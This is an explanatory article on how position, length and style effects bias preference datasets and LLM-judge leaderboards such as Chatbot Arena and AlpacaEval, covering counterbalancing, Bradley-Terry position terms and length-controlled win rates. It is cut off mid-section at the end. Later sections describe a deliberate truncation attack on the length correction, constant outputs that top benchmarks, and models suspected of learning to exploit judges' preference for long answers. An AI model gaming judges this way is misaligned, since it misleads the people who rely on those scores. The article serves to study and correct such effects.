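# Counterbalancing and statistical adjustment of presentation effects in preference datasets

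## How a choice between two answers is recorded and scored

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt (a question or instruction), two answers to it, and a label showing which answer a judge preferred. The judge may be a website visitor, a paid annotator or another language model (called an LLM judge). Developers use this data to compare and train language models, especially on requests for advice or explanation, which have no answer key.

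A judge may pick an answer because it is right, or because it was on the left, ran longer, used bold headings or sounded confident, and the recorded label is the same in every case. A presentation effect is an influence on the choice that comes from an answer's display or style rather than its content. Researchers can use counterbalancing, which shows every pair in both orders equally often, so that any effect of position falls evenly on both answers. They can also use statistical adjustment, which estimates from the votes already collected how much of a model's success is associated with its style. With either method, they have to consider that readers sometimes have good reason to prefer the longer or better laid-out answer.

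### From prompt to label

Much of the work on this problem uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any prompt, the site sends it to two models, and the two replies appear side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one reply, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation until one model seems better. The site shows the names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes.

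In a dataset of 140,000 conversations from LMArena (2025), the site's name at the time, each row records one vote. The row includes the names of the two models, the result (model A, model B, tie or both bad), the full text of both conversations, and counts of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and of markdown (the marks that display as headings, lists and bold type). It also includes the vote's place in the visitor's session, but none of the key fields gives a reason for the choice. A session can contain several votes because the newer version of the site lets a visitor continue the conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that both receive the winning answer as context. About 70% of the votes are the first in their session.

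A basic ranking needs very little of this information. The example included with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, loads three columns (the two model names and the winner) and does not use the text of the answers.

Analysts must decide how to score the votes in the winner column, and they treat ties differently. In December 2023 Arena counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of the same votes, a win scores 1, a tie 0.5, and a loss or a "both bad" vote 0. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) dropped ties from *What Wins a Vote?*, their study of the French government's arena Compar:IA.

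The labels are then used either to rank models or to train a reward model. To rank models, the analyst pools thousands of votes and gives each model a score. A reward model learns from the labels to score single answers, and its scores then steer the training of further models. The same website can supply labels for both uses. Arena publishes its rankings, and its *How It Works* tells visitors that the company also passes some of their feedback to developers to help them improve their models. A presentation effect puts a model a few places too high or too low in a ranking, while in a reward model it becomes part of what the next model learns to produce.

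### The Bradley-Terry model and its scale

Both uses mostly rest on the same formula. The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor one score and predicts a winner from the difference between two scores. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. This is a logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with one coefficient per model. Fitting it means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst has to set the overall level by convention. In its 2025 analysis, LMArena fixed the score of one old model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 1114.

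For publication, analysts stretch the scores onto a scale borrowed from chess. Zilinskas and colleagues use rating = 1000 + 400a / ln 10, so that a lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. For a lead of D points the formula becomes

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 100-point lead therefore predicts about 64% of the votes, and a 200-point lead about 76%. In late 2023, Arena called a smaller gap significant when the site's users rated the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152. That 49-point lead predicts winning about 57% of the time. A stylistic habit that raised a model's chances against equal opponents from 50% to 53% would be worth about 21 points, enough to change its rank where scores are close.

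Chatbot Arena first rated models with the Elo system, which chess federations use to update ratings after every game, so that recent games weigh more. A December 2023 post by LMSYS, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains the switch to Bradley-Terry. Unlike a chess player, a fixed language model does not improve or decline, so the order of its votes should make no difference, and fitting all the votes together gave steadier ratings. The site also draws some pairs of models more often than others, for instance to place a new model quickly, so the calculation gives votes on those pairs less weight. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a public model enters the leaderboard.

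Reward models use the same formula to score individual answers. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the score in reward modelling as a function, usually a neural network, of one prompt together with one answer, whereas a ranking gives each language model a single score. A reward model can therefore score answers that no person has seen, and its scores can depend on anything in the text that helped to predict the votes, including length.

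The formula gives each model one score, which assumes a single order from best to worst. Fang and colleagues point out that if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. The plain version also has no term for anything except which models took part, so a model's score rises just the same whether it wins because its answers are correct or because they are long.

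### Effects of the interface and effects of the answer

Some presentation effects come from the interface, such as the side on which an answer appears, the order in which a judge reads the two answers, and the time each takes to load. The site's operator controls these and can assign them without changing the text of either answer.

A programmer who sees one answer immediately and the other after ten seconds may favour the faster one regardless of quality. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes an arena for computer code that shows both results only after both models have finished writing and both programs have run. *Copilot Arena* (2025) reports on a tool that offers programmers two code suggestions inside their editor. The tool also waits for the slower model, and it shuffles which suggestion appears on top. Users became less likely to accept either suggestion as the delay grew, but the delay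 is the same for both models in a pair. Programmers can reasonably want speed, but these designs deliberately keep it out of the vote. The Copilot Arena team examined speed separately.

Other effects come from the answer's own length, markdown, emoji and tone. The model produces these along with the content, so an operator cannot randomize them without rewriting the text. They are also much harder to call biases, since a longer answer, for example, may be more complete. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper that introduced the French arena, warns that longer, more confident or more emoji-laden answers may win even where the information is no better, and that this is difficult to separate from what users really prefer.

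### An experiment with deliberately flawed answers

The clearest early evidence that such features can outweigh substance comes from an experiment in *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023). The two researchers had GPT-4 write six versions of an answer to each of 40 questions that need no special expertise. One version was correct, one had a minor factual error, one had about three minor errors, and one had about three major errors. The other two imitated learners of English, one with spelling mistakes and one with faulty grammar. Each version came in a long form of about 100 words and a short form of about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the requested mistakes. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

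The twelve versions form 66 pairs, and showing each pair in both orders for 40 questions gives 5,280 comparisons. The crowd judges were 377 workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, all with long and nearly perfect work records. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The LLM judges were GPT-4-0613 and Claude-1.3. Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, starting every version at 1000. The table gives the ratings for six of the twelve versions.

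| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes, long | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

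All four kinds of judge ranked the long correct answer first, so accuracy affected their ratings, though it had little effect on the crowd's. With the crowd, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its score by 121 points, while filling a long answer with major errors lowered it by only 66. The crowd therefore rated the long answer with major errors above the short correct one, 1025 to 970. The experts preferred the short correct answer, 1029 to 892, but their figures are less precise because some versions had as few as 28 comparisons.

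Grammar is a cleaner test than length because an ungrammatical sentence can state the same facts as a grammatical one. The crowd rated the answer with major factual errors and the ungrammatical answer about equally. The LLM judges rated the ungrammatical answer lower, GPT-4 by 90 points and Claude by 75, while the experts rated it higher by 216.

The result for length is harder to interpret. A 100-word answer usually says more than a 50-word one, so a preference for the longer answer may not be a presentation effect. The experts shared this preference, and the instructions to the LLM judges named level of detail as a criterion. The crowd's judgments are suspect because they gave 50 extra words more weight than several major errors.

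A follow-up in the same study helps to explain this. Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, GPT-4 ranked the answers sensibly, rating the short correct answer 1158 and the long one with several minor errors 993, although its overall verdict had reversed that order. GPT-4 could evidently detect many of the errors but had given other qualities more weight overall. The crd workers' ratings hardly changed. On accuracy alone, they rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955, which suggests that most workers never checked the facts. Correcting for length later cannot fix this, because the information about accuracy never got into the votes.

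Wu and Aji ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, although they published the final version at a conference in January 2025. Its findings about LLM judges therefore describe models that have long been superseded. The concern persisted after those models, at least for a while. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, also found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. For human voters, Zilinskas and colleagues still found an association between presentation and winning in more than 137,000 French votes released in July 2026. Unlike Wu and Aji, they did not alter the answers, so their results don't establish that presentation caused the wins.

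### Confounders, mediators and three remedies

Whether to correct for such a link depends on whether it comes from a confounder or a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. For example, children with larger feet read better because older children have both larger feet and more years of school. Comparing children of the same age should largely remove this association. A mediator is something through which a cause produces its effect. If a new oven bakes better bread because it gets hotter, comparing it with the old oven at the same temperature would hide the improvement, because the comparison removes the difference that produced it.

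In preference data, the same quantities can be confounders or mediators, depending on the question. Suppose capable models tend to write answers that are both longer and more often correct. A study of whether length wins votes then has to treat capability as a confounder, or it will attribute some of the effect of correctness to length. But if the question is which model people prefer, and a model wins by writing longer answers, length is a mediator, and holding it fixed may remove part of what readers valued.

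Researchers have three main remedies. They can balance by design, assigning sides at random or showing each pair in both orders, so that neither model gains from its position. They can match, counting only comparisons between answers of similar length or layout, which means discarding the rest. Or they can adjust by regression, adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference in length or formatting, much as sports statisticians add one for playing at home. Balancing suits position, which an operator can assign in the interface. For length, markdown and tone in votes already cast, only matching and regression remain, and both can remove the effect of a mediator along with that of a confounder.

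## Randomising which answer appears first

Position is the simplest presentation effect to correct, because the operator can swap two answers without changing their text. Swapping is also unlikely to remove a genuine preference, since a side assigned by chance carries no information about the answer. Balancing the two sides removes the advantage of going first from the scores, but it also makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

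### Adding position to the formula

To allow for position, the analyst adds a number d to the Bradley-Terry score difference, a − b, when A appears first and subtracts it when A appears second:

P(A wins when first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + d))

P(A wins when second) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b − d))

A positive d means the judge favours the first answer, and a negative d means it favours the second. If two answers are equally good, the first gets 60% of the votes when d = 0.4 and 88% when d = 2.

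The order-effect term is much older than language models. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, trace it to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 paper, *On extending the Bradley–Terry model to incorporate within-pair order effects*. In the classical form, appearing first multiplies an answer's odds of winning by a fixed factor, about 1.5 when d = 0.4.

If A is better than B by 0.5, or about 87 rating points, a judge with no position bias would choose A 62.2% of the time. The table shows how that percentage changes as the bias grows.

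| Position term d | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average of the two orders | Lead implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 87 points |
| 0.4 | 71.1% | 52.5% | 61.8% | 84 points |
| 2 | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% | 37 points |

With d = 0.4, an analyst who saw A only in first place would estimate its lead at 156 points, and one who saw it only in second place would estimate 17. With d = 2 and A always second, A would lose four votes in five despite being the better answer. Averaging the two orders removes the favouritism and puts A ahead in every row, but in the last row the averaged lead is less than half of A's real lead.

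The lead shrinks because the logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards either end. Going first raises A's share of the votes from 62% to 92%, a gain of 30 points, while going second lowers it to 18%, a loss of 44, even though the two shifts are equal in log-odds. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer gives every model exactly half of its balanced comparisons, regardless of quality.

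Cai and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As long as d is the same in both orders, the better answer keeps more than half of the balanced votes, and its share is always closer to half than it would be without the bias. The exact relation is

balanced share − ½ = (unbiased share − ½) × (1 − t²) / (1 − u²t²)

where t = tanh(d/2) and u = tanh((a − b)/2), and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows from zero. In a close contest u is almost zero, and the lead shrinks by a factor of about 1 − t², which is 0.96 for d = 0.4 and 0.42 for d = 2.

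The shrunken figure of 55.3% is the right one for predicting how often this judge will choose A when the order is random. Measuring how much better the judge finds A, apart from the effect of its position, requires the 62.2% figure.

### Getting the lead back

The analyst can recover the 62.2% by averaging log-odds instead of percentages. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the Bradley-Terry formula adds up their logarithms. For the second row of the table, the log-odds are 0.9 with A first and 0.1 with A second. Their mean is 0.5, which is A's true lead, and half their difference is 0.4, which is d. A regression with one extra column, holding +1 or −1 for the order, does the same for all the pairs at once.

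Skipping this step shrinks some leads proportionally more than others, whereas uniform shrinkage would compress a leaderboard without reordering it. For example, if model A leads B by 174 points, B leads C by 174 and A leads C by 347, then with d = 2 the balanced votes imply leads of 78, 78 and 183. The first two add up to 156, not 183. Cai and colleagues show that, except by coincidence, no single set of scores can reproduce such averages exactly. They add that the misfit can be small in practice, because a weak position effect acts almost like a uniform rescaling.

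The regression can separate A's lead from position bias only if the order varies. If A always came first and won 71.1% of the time, a lead of 0.5 with a position bias of d = 0.4 would fit the votes as well as a lead of 0.9 with no position bias. Similarly, if a benchmark compares fifty models with one reference model and always lists the reference first, the analyst cannot tell how much of the reference's win rate comes from its quality and how much from its position. The analyst can still rank the fifty models against one another if position bias affects them all equally.

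Showing one pair of models in both orders is enough to separate the effect of position from the models' scores, if the statistical model is right and there are enough votes. Cai and colleagues show that a loop of pairings, each shown in only one order, can also separate them. Suppose A always appears before B, B before C, and C before A, and the first answer wins 60% of the votes in all three pairings. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A, so the advantage must come from position. Swapping the order cannot separate the appeal of an answer's length from the rest of its score, because a long answer is long in either position.

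### Chance or exact balance

Tossing a coin to order each comparison gives the same average as counterbalancing in the long run, but in a small sample one answer may appear first more often than the other. Over 100 votes, the number with A first typically differs from 50 by about five, which adds some noise to A's win rate. With d = 0.4, the standard error after 100 independent votes is 4.9 percentage points under randomisation and 4.8 under exact balance, a negligible difference. With d = 2, the standard errors are 5.0 and 3.3, a large enough difference to make exact balance worthwhile.

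Counterbalancing is hard with human judges, because someone who has just chosen between two answers remembers them and will probably repeat the verdict to be consistent or resent the repeated work. A researcher can show the reversed pair to a different person, but in a public arena each visitor types a new prompt and normally nobody else judges those two answers. Arenas such as Copilot Arena therefore randomise which answer appears first. A language model that receives the two orders in separate requests has no memory of its first verdict, so counterbalancing requires only a second request.

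A position term is still useful when the order is randomised, and randomising protects the analyst if that term is somewhat wrong. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, had language models compare pairs of texts, such as cover letters, and name the features on which the texts differed. Their regression estimates one position term for all the features together, although position might influence a judge more for some features than for others. They found that this simplification hardly affected the scores as long as the order was randomised, and they confirmed this by fitting a separate term for each feature.

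### Asking a model judge twice

Shibata and Miyamura (2025), in *LCES*, graded student essays by asking a language model which of two essays was better, then asking again with the order reversed. If the model picked the same essay both times, they recorded it as the better one. Otherwise, they recorded a tie. They then trained a small neural network on 5,000 such labels to give each essay a score.

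The table shows how often reversing the order of the essays changed the verdict, and how well the final scores agreed with human graders on one of the two essay collections. The agreement measure, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, school essays | Verdicts changed, TOEFL essays | Agreement on TOEFL without correction | Agreement on TOEFL with correction |
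|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% | 51.4% | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8% | 39.0% | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6% | 23.8% | 0.628 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8% | 10.5% | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 17.0% | 0.648 | 0.645 |

The correction helped the least consistent judges most and did not help the two GPT models on these essays. All five judges are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current judges.

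A judge that guesses at random will contradict itself half the time without favouring either position, so a changed verdict doesn't prove position bias. The direction of the contradictions, meaning whether the judge picked the first or the second essay both times, is more informative. If the two verdicts are independent and the formula above holds, the expected ratio of first-essay to second-essay contradictions is e^(2d). For d = 0.4, that is a little over 2, whatever the quality of the essays.

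How contradictions are handled also affects the size of the measured lead. Counting each one as half a win for each side gives exactly the balanced average, with the same shrinkage, so the 62.2% in the example becomes 61.8% or 55.3%. Discarding them overstates the lead, because among the remaining verdicts A's lead in log-odds doubles and its share rises to 73.1%. The doubling again assumes that the two verdicts are independent, which is doubtful for a judge that answers almost the same way each time.

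### A lean towards the second answer

Position bias can favour either the first or the second answer. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models as annotators on samples from three datasets in which people had chosen the better of two answers. The models agreed with the human choice 63.03% of the time when the chosen answer appeared first and 69.30% of the time when it appeared second. The researchers suggest that the models struggle with long inputs and favour the text nearest to the final instruction.

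Some effects are much larger than the average. On summaries of Reddit posts, Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people 27.53% of the time when the summary they preferred came first and 93.80% when it came second. The formula gives a d of about −1.8 for these two figures, so the strong bias in the earlier example is plausible. This judge's agreement with people would be 61% with balanced orders, or about 71% if the two figures were averaged in log-odds. The second estimate is rough because it assumes the same quality gap between the summaries in every pair.

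Across all eight models, moving the human choice from first to second place raised agreement on summaries from 56.9% to 76.2%. On the harmlessness dataset, which six of the models could complete, the same move lowered agreement from 67.5% to 59.0%. The wording of the question may explain the reversal. The harmlessness prompt asks which answer is *more harmful*, so a judge that tends to name the second answer marks that answer as worse, and agreement is higher when the human choice comes first. Five of the six models fit this explanation, including Qwen2-7B, which tends to name the first answer. An analyst who estimated one d per judge across both datasets, in terms of the preferred answer, would average two opposite effects and get a value close to zero.

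He and colleagues also had the models score each answer alone and then compared the scores, so there was no first or second answer. Agreement with people was higher with separate scoring than with direct choices in every case they report, even though they had averaged the direct choices over both orders. For Qwen2-72B on summaries, agreement was 75.0% with separate scoring and 71.4% with direct choices.

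### The order of the scores on a rubric

Order can still affect scores when judges rate answers one at a time. Many such judges work from a rubric that describes each possible score, and those scores are also listed in some order. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether six open-weight models favour certain positions in that list. Their experiment concerns the order of score options rather than of two answers, but unlike the essay study, it compares exact balance, random order and a fixed order using the same amount of compute.

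For a five-point rubric, each judge scored every text ten times under each of three schemes. The balanced scheme used ten rotations of the list of scores, five of the ascending order and five of the descending order, so that each score appeared in each position exactly twice. The random scheme used ten shuffled lists, and the fixed scheme repeated the usual order from 1 to 5 ten times. All three schemes averaged ten readings, so none had an advantage in averaging out random errors. Part of the improvement in Shibata and Miyamura's corrected labels may have come from such an advantage, because those labels rested on two readings and the uncorrected ones on one.

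Under the balanced scheme, a judge with no position bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first position 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions about equally often. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference.

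Balancing cancels this bias by construction, but it does not necessarily bring the scores closer to human ratings. Xu and colleagues could check this in twelve combinations of judge and dataset. The balanced scheme's scores correlated better with human ratings than the fixed scheme's in eight, and the other four differences were too small to show which scheme did better. The largest gain in correlation was 0.083, for GPT-OSS-20B. Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing improves agreement only for strongly biased judges. Their figures broadly support this, although GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, also gained 0.018 on one dataset.

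Exact balance had almost no advantage over shuffling. In ten of the twelve combinations the two were statistically indistinguishable, and in the other two exact balance was ahead by about 0.015. Three different orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8%. A developer with a limited budget will therefore do nearly as well with a few random orders as with a complete set.

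A prompt can contain more than one list, and balancing the order of one does not balance the others. When Xu and colleagues asked for several scores at once, the order of the criteria affected the results in 58 of 60 tests and moved a criterion's average score by as much as 0.80 points on the five-point scale.

### Why the wrong labels remain

Balancing the order corrects totals but not individual labels. Take the example's 200 votes between A and B, with A first in half of them. Without position bias, A would win about 124. With d = 2, A wins about 92 of the 100 votes when it comes first and 18 of the 100 when it comes second, or about 111 in all. A's total falls by only 14, but position changes about 74 votes, moving 30 to A and 44 to B. Even with d = 0.4, position changes about 19 votes, while A's total changes by less than one.

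A ranking uses only the totals, so most of these errors cancel. A reward model, however, learns from each label and the text of the two answers, and in an arena most pairs of answers have only one label. If the positions were random, the wrong labels are not systematically related to the text, so they will not teach the reward model to favour a style. But the developer needs more votes to teach the same distinction, and for an unusual kind of prompt with only a few examples, the wrong labels may outnumber the right ones.

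Position bias probably does the most damage when two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues found in *Judging the Judges* (2025) that the bias depends strongly on the difference in quality. It makes sense that a judge with little else to go on would fall back on position, and these close pairs are the ones that could teach a reward model fine distinctions.

The rubric experiment also shows that a judge's top choices can change even when its average scores are stable. On datasets with four candidate answers per prompt, Xu and colleagues found that the top-scoring candidate differed between the fixed and balanced schemes on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had hardly any overall lean, it differed on 21% to 38%. A developer who trains a model on the top-scoring answers would therefore use noticeably different training data under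 the two schemes.

Adding the position term d to the reward model's formula corrects the average size of the gaps, but it cannot identify which votes depended on position. Asking a model judge twice, with the order swapped, can at least flag the doubtful labels, because those labels change. With human votes, there is usually no second verdict to compare.

### When position affects some pairs more than others

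The algebra so far assumes that a judge's d is the same for every pair. If d varies between pairs, even perfectly balanced votes can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose A's real lead over C is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, but the judge relies heavily on position when comparing A with C (d = 2) and not at all when comparing B with C. In balanced votes, A beats C 55.3% of the time and B beats C 57.4% of the time, so B ranks above A. A regression with a single d does not correct this, because it assumes that position affects both comparisons equally.

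The problem is worse when the advantage of going first depends on *which* answer goes first. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A is long and B is short. Readers who start with A tire before they reach B, so A gains 1.0 from going first, while B gains only 0.2. A then wins 73% of the votes when it goes first and 45% when it goes second, for a balanced average of 59%. The analyst can't distinguish this from a real advantage for A using the votes alone, and would need other evidence, such as how far people read.

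Judges can also differ in which side they favour. If half the voters lean towards the left answer and half lean equally towards the right, the two sides win equally often and the regression estimates d as zero, but A's measured lead still shrinks. The near-even split between sides in the votes of the French arena Compar:IA is therefore good evidence against a strong common lean, but it does not show that position never influenced a voter. The large effects above come from language models, and people may not share them.

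When the judges are LLMs, the analyst can estimate a separate position term, d, for each one. Cai and colleagues do this in DIAL, a method published in September 2026. DIAL then combines the preferences that remain after accounting for position and adjusts them towards a limited number of human votes. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks that also have human votes, and presented every comparison in both orders.

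They then deliberately unbalanced the data. They took five order-sensitive judges, swapped the display order in only 5% of comparisons, and measured how well each method predicted held-out human votes. A plain Bradley-Terry fit that pooled the judges and ignored order did much worse than it had on balanced data, while DIAL stayed stable on all three benchmarks. Adding eight artificial judges that chose by position alone made the methods without a position term even worse, but DIAL remained stable. A small number of swapped comparisons can therefore make a badly unbalanced dataset usable, as long as the analyst records the order and uses it in the analysis.

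DIAL still keeps each judge's d the same for every pair, and Cai and colleagues list richer models of position as future work. DIAL's formula for the human votes has no position term, so for those votes it depends on the site having shuffled the answers.

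## The length-controlled win rate of AlpacaEval

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their lengths, so an analyst who wants to adjust for length has to estimate its effect from existing judgments. Analysts have used regression to do this since March 2024, when AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, made a length-controlled win rate its default score. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the method, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred a model's answers if they had been as long as the competing answers.

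### One baseline and one judge

AlpacaEval has a fixed list of 805 instructions. The model under test answers all of them, and an LLM judge compares each answer with a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. In version 2.0, released in January 2024, the baseline and the judge are both GPT-4 Turbo. For each instruction, the software records the probability that the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being the better one, and the win rate is the average of the 805 probabilities. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, so developers can repeat it while they work on a model.

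AlpacaEval shuffles the order of the two answers, but at first it did not adjust for their length. The designers had built the benchmark to help develop a single model, Alpaca, and had found that human annotators, like the judge, tended to prefer long answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could raise a model's score considerably just by making it write more.

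### The formula

The correction is a logistic regression on the judge's probabilities. For a model m, the baseline b and an instruction x,

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh((len_m − len_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The difference θ_m − θ_b does the same work as the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores. The middle term is the contribution of length, and the last term allows for the instruction. In that last term, γ_x measures how hard instruction x is for the baseline, and the ψ values measure how strongly a model's chances depend on that difficulty. If the baseline is much better at code than at anything else, for example, most models will lose more often on the coding instructions.

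Dubois and colleagues include the instruction term to make the other estimates more precise. It may also guard against a confounder. If a model gives long answers to coding tasks and the baseline happens to do well on those tasks, a regression without this term would wrongly attribute the model's losses to length.

In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The formula divides by s but does not subtract the average difference, so zero still means that the two answers are equally long. The tanh function flattens the effect of large differences. It is 0.76 when the model's answer is longer by s, 0.96 at 2s and 0.995 at 3s. With φ = 0.525, length adds 0.40, 0.51 and 0.52 to the log-odds, respectively, so most of the benefit comes from the first s of extra length. This is a reasonable guess about how judges behave, but the formula assumes it, and so cannot describe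 a judge that likes somewhat longer answers and dislikes very long ones.

### Setting the length term to zero

Suppose, leaving out the instruction term, that θ_m − θ_b is −0.3 and that the model's greater length contributes +0.4. The sum is 0.1, which gives the model a win rate of 52.5%, but it is ahead of the baseline only because its outputs are longer. With equal lengths, the length contribution is zero, the sum is −0.3, and the win rate falls to 42.6%.

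The full calculation does this for every instruction and averages the results:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x ]

The judge never reads a shortened or lengthened answer. The corrected rate is a prediction about answers that nobody wrote.

The formula preserves two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and if m scores 43% against b, then b scores 57% against m, because swapping the two reverses the sign of every term. Dubois and colleagues can also use the fitted numbers to predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, although each model was compared only with the baseline.

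Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator and remove its effect because they assume that people want to compare responses of equal length.

### Fitting one model at a time

Dubois and colleagues first fit all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at one, to estimate the 805 values of γ_x. They then keep those values and estimate the other three numbers for each model from that model's own 805 judgments. For 128 models, they estimate 1,189 numbers from 103,040 judgments. They also use five-fold cross-validation (fitting on four fifths of the data and checking on the rest) and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, so that the method works on small datasets.

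Because each model is fitted separately, adding a new one does not change the scores of the old ones, which is convenient on a public leaderboard. Each model also has its own length coefficient φ, whereas Arena's later correction estimates one coefficient for all models and scales length differently.

### Asking for brief or detailed answers

If the correction works, telling a model to write more or less should hardly change its score. Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their usual prompt, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table shows the scores for the concise and detailed versions, and its last two columns convert the gap between them into rating points. This conversion is approximate because each win rate is an average over many instructions.

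| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled, concise to detailed | Raw gap in points | Length-controlled gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 313 | 68 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 125 | 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 186 | 107 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 201 | 116 |
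| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% | 106 | 71 |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% | 66 | 76 |

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 22.9% to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. Dubois and colleagues summarise the whole test by dividing the standard deviation of a model's three scores by their mean. This ratio fell from about 25% to 10%.

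That summary somewhat overstates the method's effect. The correction raised most of the scores, so dividing by the mean would have shrunk the figure even if the gaps had stayed the same. In rating points, the correction removed about four fifths of the gap for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but only about 40% for Claude 2.1 and the June version of GPT-4, and it slightly widened the gap for Alpaca-7B.

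Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, because a model that tries to be brief may leave out something useful, and its answers should then score lower. The test cannot separate this loss of quality from length bias that the regression failed to remove.

On the leaderboard of March 2024, most of the leading models gained from the correction because their answers were shorter than the baseline's. The June version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged little more than half the baseline's length, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. An open model from Snorkel, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. The models that lost the most were open models trained further on preference feedback, which fits the suspicion that some of them had learned to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

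### Truncated answers

Because the fits are separate, a model's φ is estimated by comparing the model's own results across instructions, to see whether it did better where its answer was unusually long for the pair. Any other reason its short answers are bad will also affect φ. If a model sometimes breaks off after a few words, for instance, the regression will tend to attribute those losses to length and predict that longer answers would have won.

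Dubois and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge gave this set a raw win rate of 3.7%. Because the very short answers lost and those of equal length won, the regression without a penalty on φ predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. But the intact answers had been selected because they were much better than the baseline's, so they are little evidence of how the others would have done at full length.

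The remedy is a weak penalty on φ, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the score of the truncated answers to 12.2%, and Dubois and colleagues saw no perceptible change for non-adversarial models. The corrected score is still more than three times the raw win rate. Truncation would not have raised GPT-4's score, however, since the three ordinary GPT-4 entries on the March leaderboard scored between 30% and 38% after correction. The correction also inflates the score of a model whose failures happen to be short, even when no one intends to exploit it.

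Controlling for length does not make the judge hard to fool in other ways. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) later showed that constant, uninformative outputs could reach top scores even on the length-controlled win rate.

### Answers that are always longer

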